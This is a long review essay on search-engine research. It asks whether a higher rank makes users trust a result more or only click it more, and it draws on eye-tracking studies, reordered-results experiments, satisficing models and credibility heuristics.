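# Does a higher search rank make a result more trusted, or only more clicked?

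## What rank, clicks and trust mean in studies of search

A search engine answers a query with a list of web pages, with the pages its software scores highest at the top. People click the first few results far more often than the rest, and many researchers have inferred from this that people also trust them more. Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021), for example, write in *Misplaced trust?* that users follow Google's ranking more than their own assessments, which "implies a high level of trust" that the best results come first. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), a paper about social media feeds, takes from earlier search research the stronger claim that a result's position affects how credible people find it, whatever the result contains.

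People may trust higher-ranked results more, but clicks alone do not establish this. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024) note that earlier studies used click rates as a stand-in for trust and did not ask people what they trusted. In the paper's 2023 preprint, *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, they state the open question as "do people believe that higher-ranked information is more trustworthy?"

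Clicks on search results don't always show which sources a person trusts. Suppose a woman wants to know how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The first result is a recipe blog she has never heard of. The fourth is the national food safety agency, and the short text under its title gives the number of days. She believes it and doesn't click, because her question is answered. She then opens the blog because it is at the top and she feels like fried rice, though she wouldn't trust the blogger on food poisoning. The search engine's log records one click at rank 1 and none at rank 4, so a researcher who treated clicks as a sign of trust would wrongly conclude that she trusted the blog and not the agency.

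The same confusion exists outside search. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting them, whether or not they can be monitored or controlled. They distinguished this willingness from behaviour that only looks trusting. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a manager would punish the colleague for cheating, or because she has nothing to lose. A click often carries just as little risk, since the searcher can close the blog after three seconds and takes a real risk only when she eats the rice.

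### The results page, rank and click rate

A results page is the page a search engine returns for a query, usually a list of about ten results. Each result appears as a snippet, which consists of a title, an address and a short text. Google's *Control your snippets in search results* uses the word only for the short text, which Google's software draws mainly from the web page itself, but search researchers often mean the whole entry. Snippets matter for trust because users judge credibility first from the snippet and again from the page behind it, with limited means of doing so either time (Lewandowski 2012, *Credibility in Web Search Engines*). Someone who rates a result without clicking it can rate only the snippet and what they already know of the source.

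Rank is a result's place in the list, and a higher rank is nearer the top, so rank 1 is higher than rank 2. Counting positions is more complicated on a live page. According to Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, an AI Overview (a summary, with links, that Google's software generates) takes up one position, which all its links share, while advertisements take up none. Position 11 might be the first result on the second page or a prominent panel at the top right of the first page. Researchers studying rank mostly avoid these complications by showing participants ten plain links and nothing else. This makes the experiments cleaner, but their findings are about a simpler page than the one people now see on Google.

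Click rate is the number of clicks on a result divided by the number of times the engine showed it. Google generally counts a result as shown when it is on the current page of results, even if the user never scrolls down to it. Suppose an engine shows two results 1,000 times each. All 1,000 people look at the result at rank 1 and 200 click it, for a click rate of 20%. Only 100 people scroll down to the result at rank 9 and 20 click it, for a click rate of 2%. The click rates differ by a factor of ten, even though one in five of the people who saw each result clicked it. So a low click rate can come from people who saw a result and passed it over, or from people who never saw it and so can't have formed an opinion of it.

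### Relevance, accuracy and trustworthiness

Relevance is how well a result fits the query. Accuracy is whether its content is true. For a search on how long cooked rice keeps, a page that gives the wrong number of days is relevant but inaccurate. Perceived trustworthiness is how reliable a person thinks a result or its source is. Unlike accuracy, it depends on the person judging, so researchers measure it by asking people, typically with a rating scale.

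Mayer and colleagues broke trustworthiness into three parts, which researchers later carried over to online sources:

- Ability is the set of skills and competences that gives a party influence in some particular domain. A food agency has it for storage times and probably not for wedding menus.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the party seems to want to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit motive.
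- Integrity is the perception that the party keeps to principles the person trusting finds acceptable. Consistency alone does not count, since someone can be consistently selfish.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. A firm that makes rice cookers may know a lot about rice and still have a reason to slant its advice. Williams-Ceci and colleagues describe how researchers studying online information added more specific qualities, such as how authoritative and objective a source seems. Authority roughly corresponds to ability, and objectivity partly overlaps with benevolence and integrity. Researchers have not settled on how to measure trust as a whole. Some ask participants a single question about trustworthiness, and others combine ratings on several scales.

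Credibility is closely related to trust. Metzger and Flanagin (2015), in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*, describe it as believability, which rests largely on trustworthiness and expertise, and they stress that it is the receiver's perception, not a fixed property of the information. Rieh (2009), in *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information*, gives two examples to show why trustworthiness in the narrow sense is not enough for credibility. A thoroughly honest friend may know nothing about the subject, and a professor who knows it well may have a reputation for bias. Studies of search results seldom distinguish the two terms this clearly. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues reworded their rating question to make it clearer, they defined a trustworthy source as "authoritative, credible, unbiased, and reliable", which makes expertise and credibility part of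 trustworthiness. In this literature, "perceived trustworthiness" and "perceived credibility" are for most purposes the same measure.

Relevance and credibility also overlap, and this causes more trouble. Rieh writes that library and information scientists long treated relevance as a match of topic, until studies in the 1990s found that people also weigh credibility, authority and accuracy, among other things, when they judge whether a document is relevant to them. A participant who rates a snippet 80 out of 100 for relevance may or may not have considered the source's credibility. An experiment that compares clicks with relevance ratings can therefore show that people favor highly ranked results over more relevant ones, but it can't isolate what they believed about the sources.

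### Three things a searcher can trust

A person can trust the search engine, the order in which it lists results, or an individual result and its source. Metzger and Flanagin similarly note that a reader may reach different judgments about Wikipedia, one of its entries, and the people who wrote that entry. Twenty years earlier, Mayer and colleagues had warned more generally that researchers who do not specify who is trusting whom tend to switch from one object of trust to another without noticing.

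Trust in the engine is an attitude to a company or tool, such as whether someone thinks Google is fair and competent. It need not involve any particular search. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured it separately, by asking participants at the end whether they trusted the search engine whose page showed the results.

Trust in the ordering is the narrower belief that the engine puts the best results first. Before using the search interface, participants in the workshops behind *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) said they wanted ranked results to be free of bias and, in one participant's words, "not driven by marketing". They were describing what search systems should provide, though, and a person can want this while doubting that Google provides it.

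Trust in a result is belief in what the page or its publisher says about the searcher's question. Whether a higher rank makes people trust a result more concerns only this kind of trust.

Several well-known studies with "trust" in the title are about trust in how a search engine orders its results. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reports an eye-tracking experiment on trust in Google's ability to rank results by relevance, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues call the title misleading for this reason. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) repeats that experiment and uses "trust" in the same sense. The researchers recorded where participants looked and what they clicked, and collected 5,000 relevance judgements but no credibility ratings. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell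 (2007) saw people try top results that looked less relevant to the task, and thought the probable reason was high confidence in the engine's ranking. These are all reasonable uses of "trust", but a reader who knows only the titles could easily take the studies for evidence about belief in the results themselves.

*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) models trust in the ordering mathematically. Its user decides, result by result, whether looking further is worth the effort. In the "trust regime", the ranking has proved so dependable that she looks at rank 1 and then stops with probability 1, whatever that result's quality. Outside this regime, she stops at rank 1 only if the result's quality clears a threshold. Both cases can leave the same record, a visit to the top result and none below it, even though she relied on the ranker in the first and found the result good enough in the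 second. Neither case requires her to think the source is honest.

Lewandowski's account of ranking suggests that trusting the order of search results is different from trusting the results themselves. Search engines rank pages largely by popularity, which they judge by links from other pages, clicks and the time people spend on a page. Credibility affects rank indirectly, to the extent that people link to and visit credible pages. A user can therefore be right that Google puts the most useful or popular page first and still have good reason to doubt that page.

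Trust can also spread from one object to another. Rieh describes "conferred credibility", in which people believe something because of the reputation of whoever passed it on. Rieh's example is that Google might lend its own credibility to sponsored links, because most people do not know that advertisers pay for them. Rank could plausibly affect trust in this way, but only if people take a higher place as a stronger endorsement. If Google's reputation raised trust in all ten results equally, the first would gain no more than the ninth.

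### Two causal questions, and why rank must be random

The two causal questions are whether moving a result up the list makes people click it more and whether it makes them rate it as more trustworthy. The answers matter most when an engine ranks false information high and accurate information low. If rank affects both clicks and trust, a false medical claim at rank 1 gets more readers and is believed more, while an accurate page at rank 8 gets fewer readers and is believed less. If rank affects only clicks, the false claim still gets more readers, but its position doesn't make them more likely to believe it.

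Records of ordinary searches cannot settle either question, because engines try to put better results higher. Suppose people rate the food agency's page 4 out of 5 and the blog 2 out of 5 wherever they appear, so rank has no effect on trust. If the engine puts the agency first and the blog second in 90% of searches, and reverses them in the rest, the average rating is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 at rank 1 and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 at rank 2. A researcher who compared the two ranks might well attribute the 1.6-point gap to position, when all of it comes from the sources. The same problem affects clicks. Engines also use clicks as a ranking signal, so a high rank brings clicks, which then help keep the result high.

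Shuffling the list removes the false gap. If a coin toss decides which of the two pages goes first, both ranks average 3.0. With ten results in random order, each has a one in ten chance of landing at any given rank, so over many participants every rank holds the same mix of good and bad sources. Any remaining difference between ranks, beyond chance, is caused by rank. If people did add half a point to whatever came first, the shuffled averages would still show that half point, without the quality of the sources mixed into it.

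Showing results in a few fixed orders only partly separates the effect of rank from that of quality. Schultheiß and colleagues, following Pan and colleagues, showed one group Google's original order, another the same list with the first two results swapped, and a third the whole list reversed. Each result therefore appeared in only two or three positions, and the results Google had ranked lowest were always at the top of the reversed page. In the three experiments that Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran in 2022, by contrast, the accurate results appeared in a new random order for each participant, who then both clicked on results and rated them.

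Randomizing the order of results doesn't explain the link between clicking and trust, because participants still choose what to click. If they rate the results they clicked as more trustworthy, they may have clicked because they trusted those results, or they may have come to trust them to justify a choice they had already made.

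## Why people might click the top result

People tend to click near the top even when researchers shuffle the results. Most explanations researchers have offered involve saving effort or finding relevant pages, and don't depend on people believing that the top result is more trustworthy.

### The cognitive miser

In the 1980s the psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor described people as cognitive misers, who save mental effort by using shortcuts, or heuristics, instead of full analysis. Someone who buys a familiar brand of rice cooker without comparing models is using a heuristic. Ten search results contain a lot of text to weigh, and clicking the top one saves the searcher most of that work.

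*Cognitive Biases in Search* (Azzopardi, 2021) reviews 35 papers that tested how shortcuts and biases affect searching. It draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, effortful thinking. Fast thinking leads to more errors, but Azzopardi points out that it also leads to good decisions most of the time. Clicking the top result without much thought therefore isn't necessarily a mistake.

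The theory doesn't specify which shortcut searchers take. A searcher might click the top result because it is the quickest to reach, without thinking about its source. Or she might not check the source because she assumes that anything at the top must be reliable. Both shortcuts save effort, but only the second would raise her trust in the result.

Before their experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues predicted that people would take rank as a signal of trustworthiness, which they called a second form of cognitive miser behaviour. When trust ratings did not vary with rank, they concluded that other miserly motives, such as convenience, were more likely to explain the clicks. Cognitive-miser theory is therefore consistent with trust either depending on rank or not, so researchers can only test it once they have specified which shortcut they mean.

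### Satisficing

Satisficing means taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in the 1950s, arguing that people lack the time and mental capacity to always find the best option. A searcher who satisfices reads the results from the top and clicks the first acceptable one.

Suppose 1,000 people each see ten results in random order. They trust all ten equally and would rate each one 4 out of 5. Each person has a 0.7 chance of finding any given result acceptable, which might mean only that the snippet seems to cover the question. Everyone reads down the list and clicks the first acceptable result.

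Suppose 1,000 people read search results from the top down and click the first one they find acceptable, and each result is acceptable to 70% of the people who read it. At rank 1, 700 people click. The other 300 read rank 2, where 210 click, and the remaining 90 read rank 3, where 63 click. The click rates at the first three ranks are therefore 70%, 21% and 6.3%, and the rate at rank *k* is 0.7 × 0.3^(*k*−1). The top result gets about eleven times as many clicks as the third, although nobody trusts it more than the others and each result is equally likely to satisfy someone who reads it. Researchers who fit models to search logs call a formal version of this reading rule the cascade model.

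If the same people read all ten results and clicked the best one, each rank would get about 10% of the clicks, because the shuffling makes the best result equally likely to be at any rank. The steep curve comes entirely from people reading in order and stopping before the end.

People may judge whether a result is acceptable partly by how trustworthy it seems. If so, they will trust the result they click more than the ones they skipped. But in a shuffled list, doubtful sources are as common at rank 1 as at rank 9, so average trust is still no higher near the top.

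In *Predictive Modeling of First-Click Behavior in Web-Search*, O'Brien, Keane and Smyth tested this rule against the alternative of comparing all the results. Thirty students in Dublin answered 16 computer science questions, such as who invented Java, on a simulated Google page that showed the results either in Google's order or in reverse. Software scored how well each result's text matched the question. The "threshold" model predicted a click on the first result that scored above a fixed level, and the "comparison" model predicted a click on the most relevant result of the whole set. With the results in Google's order, the threshold model correctly predicted 61% of first clicks and the comparison model 25%. With the order reversed, the figures were 34% and 9%. Guessing at random would have been right 10% of the time.

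These figures count against the idea that people carefully compare all ten results, but they are weaker evidence that people judge each result in turn. In *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) reported from the same experiment that 70% of first clicks went to the top result in the normal order and 41% in the reversed order. A rule of always clicking the top result therefore seems to predict clicks better than the threshold model in both conditions. That rule can't explain every click, because some students went to the bottom of the reversed list to find the most relevant result.

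Azzopardi raises a different objection, that a question like "Who invented Java?" has no obvious best result. Any page that names the inventor answers it completely, so someone looking for the best page and someone looking for an adequate one could reasonably click the same result.

Other evidence for satisficing comes from changing the list. Keane and colleagues mention an earlier study by O'Brien and Keane in which people were more likely to choose a highly relevant result when many irrelevant ones followed it than when other fairly relevant ones came before it. This is what we would expect if people satisfice, because some would settle for an earlier result that was good enough. Layout also affects how many results people consider. Kammerer and Gerjets (2014), in *The Role of Search Result Position and Source Trustworthiness*, describe an experiment by Resnick and colleagues in which most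 people using an ordinary list chose the first result they found appropriate. When a table showed the same kind of information, with separate columns for titles, excerpts and addresses, at least half the participants looked at more of the results, or all of them, before choosing.

### The cost of reading further

A searcher who satisfices stops at the first result that meets a fixed standard. Another searcher might decide after each result whether reading one more is worth the time. Suppose reading the next snippet takes 5 seconds, and she thinks it has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a clearly better page. If the better page would save her 30 seconds, reading on saves 3 seconds on average but takes 5, so she should stop. If it would save her two minutes, the average saving is 12 seconds and she should continue. She would stop early on a trivial question and read more on an important one,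 even if she had no view about which sources are honest.

Information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed in the 1990s, treats searchers in roughly this way, by analogy with animals looking for food. In this theory, people guess what lies behind a link from its "information scent", which is how closely its words seem to match their goal (Gerjets and Kammerer, 2010, *Topical Relevance and Information Quality in Cognitive Models of Web Search Behavior*). For someone looking up medical treatments for cancer, a result containing "patient", "dose" and "beam" has a strong scent because she associates those words with treatment. Scent alone can't explain why people prefer the top of a shuffled list, since shuffling spreads strong and weak scents evenly over the ranks. The preference has to come from the effort of reading further down.

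Clicks don't always fall steadily with each step down the list, as they would if they depended only on effort. Azzopardi describes an analysis of search logs by Wu and colleagues in which the tenth result got more clicks than the ninth, and the first result on the next page got more than either. Wu and colleagues attributed this to people giving extra weight to the first and last items in a list. It may also matter that anyone who turns to the second page has already decided to keep looking. Effort can explain most of the decline in clicks, but not these increases.

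### Rank as a sign of relevance

People may also click the top result because they have learned that it is usually the most relevant. On this view, which Azzopardi attributes to Pan and colleagues, taking the top result is a "fast and frugal heuristic that exploits the regularity of the information environment". Relying on the engine's ordering saves people time.

To test whether Google tends to put better results first, Keane and colleagues gave shuffled sample lists from their experiment to 14 students who had not taken part in it. The students ranked the results by how likely they would be to select them, and their average rankings matched Google's closely (*r*² = 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match). At least for these computer science questions, a student who accepted Google's order would seldom have gone far wrong.

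People may favour high results partly because they prefer whatever comes first in a list, and not only because they have learned to trust the search engine. Keane and colleagues cite another finding by O'Brien and Keane, that people still favoured high results when they saw them as plain text lists. They also note that people are known to like items at the beginning of written lists in general.

Shuffling the results can test the explanation, because participants who don't know that the order is random should keep their usual expectations about rank. If they believe that high results are more relevant, they should rate the same page as more relevant at rank 1 than at rank 8. If they only use rank to decide where to start reading, and then judge each result for themselves, their ratings should not vary with rank.

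### Rank as a sign of credibility

For rank to raise trust in a result, a searcher has to take a high position as evidence that the source is reliable. People certainly use shortcuts to judge credibility. Metzger and Flanagin describe six that they and a colleague found among internet users:

- Reputation: people find a source whose name they recognise more credible than an unfamiliar one.
- Endorsement: people believe sources that others believe or recommend, including strangers whose ratings a site has added together.
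- Consistency: people believe information when another independent source agrees with it.
- Self-confirmation: people believe information that supports what they already think.
- Expectancy violation: people distrust a site that isn't what they expected, for example because it has spelling mistakes or asks for too much personal information.
- Persuasive intent: people distrust information that seems to be trying to sell them something.

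Search rank isn't on the list, but it could work through one of the shortcuts that are. A searcher who thinks Google ranks pages by popularity might treat the top result as endorsed by many other people. This depends on what she believes about ranking, and a searcher who thinks companies pay for the top places would draw the opposite conclusion.

Metzger and Flanagin also describe a theory by the psychologist B. J. Fogg that helps to separate these possibilities. In his theory, a cue affects a credibility judgement only if the person notices it and then interprets it as good or bad. Kammerer and Gerjets apply this to search results, and argue that rank is a very noticeable cue in a vertical list. But someone who notices that the recipe blog comes first could take that to mean it is popular, relevant, well optimised for Google, or reliable. Only the last interpretation gives her a reason to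 believe its advice on food poisoning.

In *Trust Online*, Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010) observed and interviewed 102 first-year university students in Chicago as they looked things up on the open web. They found that students put considerable trust in search engines, and that how students reached a site was an important part of how they judged it. This fits the idea of conferred credibility, though Google's reputation may raise trust in all ten results equally.

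Searchers respond to credibility cues when they can see them easily. Gerjets and Kammerer report an experiment in which 30 students spent 20 minutes researching low-fat and low-carb diets. Half saw a standard list of results, and half saw the same list with a label next to each address, such as "Science/Institutions" or "Shops/Companies". Students with the labels paid less attention to commercial results and were more likely to choose advice sites. Information scent can't easily explain the difference, since the labels didn't change how well any result matched the topic. Gerjets and Kammerer propose adding "epistemic scent" to the theory, meaning the cues in a result that suggest trustworthy information. Their examples, which don't include rank, are words like "scientific" and "journal" and addresses ending in ".org".

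### High stakes and the puzzle of health searches

In theory, people rely less on shortcuts when a mistake would have serious consequences. Under the heuristic-systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken published in 1980, how thoroughly people examine a message depends on their motivation and ability to do so. Metzger's version for online credibility distinguishes a "heuristic" strategy, a quick look at surface features or a gut feeling, from an "analytic" one that considers many cues more deeply. By this account, someone looking up a band would settle for a quick look, while someone making a medical decision would check more carefully. An earlier survey by Flanagin and Metzger fits this prediction, as people reported making more effort to verify factual information than entertainment.

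Williams-Ceci and colleagues draw the same prediction from cognitive-miser theory, but note that health searches seem to contradict it. Medical questions are high-stakes, yet several studies found that people still relied on rank when choosing which health results to click. They suggest that people may think the top results are the most trustworthy. If so, careful searchers would have a reason to click them, and would be using rank to help judge a source.

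This hypothesis is reasonable, but there is less to explain than it seems, because higher standards don't remove the effect of rank. If the question in the satisficing example were medical, and people accepted any given result with probability 0.4 instead of 0.7, the first three ranks would get 40%, 24% and 14.4% of the clicks. The curve is flatter, but the top result still gets the most. Even if people accepted only one result in ten, 10% would click rank 1 and about 4% would click rank 10, while around a third would reach the end of the page without clicking anything. Rank stops mattering only if people read the whole list before they choose.

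People may also do their careful checking after they click. In *Searching the Web for conflicting topics*, Salmerón, Kammerer and García-Carrión (2013) found that students used a "top link" shortcut to move through the results but were more systematic when deciding which pages to bookmark for further study. Opening a page takes little effort, so it makes sense to save careful checking for deciding what to keep. In a survey of 3,991 American adults by Metzger and Flanagin, people reported using both analytic and heuristic strategies, so a person can use rank to choose a page and still examine the source properly after opening it.

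The model depends on ability as well as motivation. Someone who badly wants to choose the right treatment may not know how to tell a good medical source from a bad one, and so may still rely on rank. It is also unclear how motivated participants in experiments are. In the diet study, students were advising an imaginary friend, and someone with a real diagnosis might behave differently.

Kammerer and Gerjets report that in interviews and surveys, web users generally seem to know they should evaluate the trustworthiness of sources on controversial medical questions. But when researchers watch them search and ask them to describe their thinking, they seldom mention a website's type or reputation as a reason for choosing a result. This fits convenience better than a considered belief that the top source is reliable, though people don't always notice the assumptions they act on.

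### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict the same clicks but different ratings, so more ordinary click data can't decide between them. If people click high results because they think those results are more relevant or more trustworthy, they should also rate them higher, even when the order is random. If they click to save time, rank should affect clicks but not ratings of relevance or trustworthiness, which is the pattern Williams-Ceci and colleagues found. These predictions assume that people use the same shortcut when they rate a result as when they click it, but they may not if they slow down to answer a rating question.

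Several explanations can be true at once. Someone may start at the top because she expects relevant results there, and stop because the first one is good enough. The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own.

| Explanation | Clicks when rank is random | Relevance ratings | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive miser | More at the top | Depends on the shortcut | Higher at the top if people use rank to judge sources; the same at every rank if they only want a quick choice |
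| Satisficing | More at the top, and a steeper drop when more results are good enough | Same at every rank | Same at every rank |
| Cost of reading further | More at the top, and a gentler drop when a better page is worth more | Same at every rank | Same at every rank |
| Rank as a sign of relevance | More at the top | Higher at the top | Same at every rank, unless people treat relevance as a reason for trust |
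| Rank as a sign of credibility | More at the top | Same at every rank, unless people count credibility as part of relevance | Higher at the top |

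## Eye-tracking and reordered results pages

Unlike a click log, an eye-tracker can show which results a person looked at but didn't click. It is a camera system that follows where someone's eyes point on a screen. Researchers mostly count fixations, which are moments when the gaze rests on one spot for a fraction of a second and the person takes in what is there. If a searcher looks at the first two results and clicks the first, failing to notice the second can't explain her choice. In the mid-2000s, researchers at Cornell University used this kind of evidence to argue that students trusted Google's ranking, an effect they called "trust bias".

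### What the Cornell students looked at

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked whether search engines could learn from clicks which results are relevant. In the first phase of their study, 34 undergraduates completed ten tasks using Google. Five asked for a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, and five asked for a particular page, such as the route map for Greyhound buses. Students chose their own queries. Software between their browsers and Google removed the advertisements and logged the clicks. The eye-tracker produced usable data for 29 students.

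The students looked at the first two results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more. They looked at lower results less and less, and there was another drop after about rank 6 because only five or six results fit on the screen without scrolling.

Before clicking the top result, students had looked at the second in 57% of cases, the third in 30% and the fifth in 9%. On average, they had looked at about one of the five results below the top one. The tracker missed some looks, since it registered a look at the top result itself in only 91% of these cases. Even so, many of these clicks came after students had compared the top result with few or no others, as we would expect if they were satisficing.

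*Eyetracking in Online Search*, by Granka, Feusner and Lorigo, describes an analysis of college students' eye movements in which only about a fifth of the sequences followed the rank order strictly. About two thirds jumped around the list, typically skipping one result. A model in which people read from the top and stop at the first acceptable result is therefore often wrong about individual searches, though it roughly describes the average searcher.

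### Swapping the first two results

Joachims and colleagues saw two possible reasons why rank 1 got more clicks than rank 2. Google may usually put the more relevant result first, in which case the students were choosing well. Or the students may have preferred the first result because Google had put it there. To test these explanations, the researchers recruited 22 more students and showed each student one of three versions of Google. One group saw the normal order, another saw the first two results swapped, and the third saw the whole page reversed. The eye tracker worked for 16 students, six in the normal group and five in each of the others. None of the students suspected that anyone had changed the results.

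Five other people judged relevance by ordering the results according to how promising each snippet looked. The table shows how often students clicked only the first or only the second result, depending on which one the judges preferred. It leaves out the pages where students clicked neither (a little over half) and the six where they clicked both.

| Judges' view of the top two results | Normal order: clicked only rank 1 | Normal order: clicked only rank 2 | Swapped order: clicked only rank 1 | Swapped order: clicked only rank 2 |
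|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 more relevant | 19 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Equally relevant | 9 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Rank 2 more relevant | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 |

Students clicked rank 1 more often than rank 2 even when the judges thought rank 2 was better, but relevance also mattered. With the two groups combined, rank 1 got 34 clicks to rank 2's 2 when the judges thought rank 1 was better, 20 to 4 when they saw no difference, and 15 to 9 when they thought it was worse. If students had chosen by relevance alone, nearly all the clicks in that last case would have gone to rank 2.

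Joachims and colleagues gave the name "trust bias" to this preference for the top result, even over a more relevant one that the student has also seen. In 2005 they concluded that users rely heavily on the engine to judge which pages are relevant, and that this trust affects what they click. Two years later, in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues concluded from the same clicks only that position influences the decision to click, and offered trust in the engine as a conjecture. In both papers they described trust as difficult to measure explicitly. The more cautious conclusion is better supported, but researchers kept the name and later made trust bias a term in formulas that predict clicks.

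The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment had no condition that could test it. The researchers could have told some students that the list was in random order or came from an engine they had never heard of. If trust in Google caused the preference for rank 1, that preference should have been weaker in those groups. The earlier finding that people favour the top of a plain text list suggests that some of it would have remained.

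The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Joachims and colleagues tested the difference between the top and bottom rows and got *p* = 0.003 in each group, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But the test treats every results page as independent, and the two groups had only 11 students with usable eye data between them. A student who always clicks the top result is therefore counted many times, as if each page were new evidence. They gave a similar warning about another test in the 2007 article.

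### Reversing the whole page

The reversed page was a much larger change, because it put Google's tenth result at the top. Students who saw it looked at more results than the normal group did, and the average rank of the results they clicked was 4.03, compared with 2.66 for the normal group. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query versus 0.80.

The average rank students clicked would have stayed at 2.66 if they had clicked by position alone, and gone to about 8.3 if they had found the same pages wherever those pages were, since reversing ten results moves the one at rank 2 to rank 9. The actual average moved only about a quarter of the way. Students noticed that something was wrong with the top results and looked further down, but most didn't look far enough.

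Students who saw the reversed order clicked on less relevant pages. Joachims and colleagues compared only clicks on the top five results and scored each clicked result by its place in the judges' ranking, so a higher score means less relevant. The average was 2.67 for students who saw the normal or swapped order and 3.27 for those who saw the reversed one. They called this "quality bias". When the choices are poor, people click results they would otherwise have skipped, so a click means that a result looked better than the others the person saw, not necessarily that it looked good.

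Joachims and colleagues found a way to use clicks despite both biases. If a student skips rank 2 and clicks rank 3, she has probably seen both and probably prefers rank 3. In the first phase, preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges' relevance ratings 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 90% of the time. We can therefore learn something about relevance from clicks. The researchers had no judgements of trustworthiness, so we can't tell how well the same clicks would have predicted those.

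### "In Google we trust"

Pan and colleagues published the best-known account of the reordering experiment in 2007. They compared gaze, clicks and relevance judgements across the normal, swapped and reversed orders. Students strongly favoured results in high positions, even when the snippets there were less relevant. They looked more carefully at the pages with worse rankings but still succeeded at fewer tasks. Pan and colleagues concluded that students trusted Google's ability to rank results by relevance.

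This experiment is very probably the second phase of the Cornell study rather than a new one. The two papers share five authors, and both describe ten tasks, the same three orders and five outside judges. In *Eye tracking and online search*, a later survey of the group's work, Lorigo, Haridasan and colleagues count three eye-tracking experiments. They say that Pan and colleagues' article and two others describe the first two, while the third was new to the survey. Since the first experiment used ordinary Google pages, the reordered pages must belong to the second. Researchers who cite both papers as separate evidence of trust are therefore probably counting the same 16 students twice.

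Pan and colleagues also relied on a doubtful sign of trust. According to Schultheiß and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, the original hypothesis was that students would show "explicit trust" if they looked at the top two results about equally often in all three orders. But anyone who starts reading at the top of a page will look at the top two results, whether or not they trust Google. With about five students in each group, the experiment could also easily have found no significant difference even if there was one.

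Trust in sources was unlikely to matter in these tasks. A student looking for the Greyhound route map has little reason to wonder whether Greyhound is honest about its routes. She needs to find the right page, and Google's order is a good guide to that. Trust would be more likely to matter if she were asking whether a supplement is safe, because several pages would match her question and some would be selling the supplement.

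The idea that people click high results to save effort, rather than because they trust them, fits the same finding equally well. Williams-Ceci and colleagues later cited the finding as support for this idea in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*.

### The replication in Germany

In April 2016, Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany, using new tasks such as finding the year in which a Hamburg women's clinic opened. This time, the researchers gave students a fixed results page for each task instead of letting them type their own queries. After each task, the students themselves, rather than outside judges, rated the relevance of every snippet from 0 to 100.

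The students looked at the pages much as the Cornell group had. Those who saw reversed pages spent 37.6 seconds on each one, against 16.5 seconds for the normal order, and made more than twice as many fixations. Their clicks were different, though. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks on the normal page, and still got about 55% when the researchers moved it to rank 2 and about 50% when they moved it to the bottom. On the reversed page, none of the top five positions got more than about 10% of first clicks, whereas the top position got 41% in the earlier Dublin experiment by Keane and colleagues.

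Schultheiß and colleagues then compared the effects of position and relevance using the F statistic, which is larger when a factor explains more of the variation relative to what is left unexplained. Position had a larger effect than relevance on where students looked (F = 7.5 versus 3.6), but relevance had a larger effect on what they clicked (33.7 versus 8.3). The effect of position was statistically significant for both looking and clicking, so these students did favour high results.

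The authors suggest that their students may have been unusually good searchers, since most were studying library and information science or a similar subject and may have taken courses on web searching. They also think that people in general may have got better at searching since the original study. I think the fixed queries are a third possible explanation, because they guaranteed that every student saw a prepared page, whereas the Cornell students could type a bad query.

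The relevance ratings may partly reflect the clicks they are supposed to explain, because students gave them after finishing each task, when many already knew which page had the answer. A student who had just found the clinic's opening year on a page would naturally rate its snippet as relevant. Outside judges avoid this problem but may disagree with the searcher about what looks promising. Both methods measure relevance rather than trust. A second slider under each snippet, asking how much the student trusted the source, would have provided data on trust.

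### Seeing the right result and not clicking it

The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell gave 18 adults 12 tasks on pages from MSN Search, and put the best result at rank 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8. When the best result was at rank 4 and the task was to find a particular website, 72% of people looked at it and 39% clicked it. At the same rank, when the task was to find a piece of information, 89% (16 people) looked at it and only 17% (three people) clicked it.

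People looked at the best result for about as long in both kinds of task, so those seeking information didn't simply overlook it. You can recognize a website you're looking for by its name and address, but a snippet often doesn't show whether the page has the information you need, so it makes sense to try the top result first. Guan and Cutrell suggest that people seeking information either trusted the search engine more or examined the high results less critically, and their eye data fit both explanations.

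### Adding credibility cues to the list

Two other groups of researchers varied both the rank of the results and how credible their sources looked. Unkel and Haas (2015), in *Credibility and Search Engines*, asked 247 students at a German university to research two controversial issues, rent control and the law on online streaming. Each student got a working results page with eight relevant results and could open as many as they liked in five minutes. The researchers made eight versions of the page so that every result appeared once at each rank. This separates rank from the quality of the results much better than swapping or reversing a list does.

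They also varied three cues: whether a result came from a well-known news site or a private blog, whether its snippet presented one or both sides of the issue, and whether a line of text said that many or few users recommended it. For the first click, each step down the list multiplied the odds of a click by 0.46, while coming from a news site instead of a blog multiplied them by 5.27, so a news site was worth about two places in the ranking. For later clicks, the multipliers were 0.82 and 2.98, so a news site was worth between five and six places.

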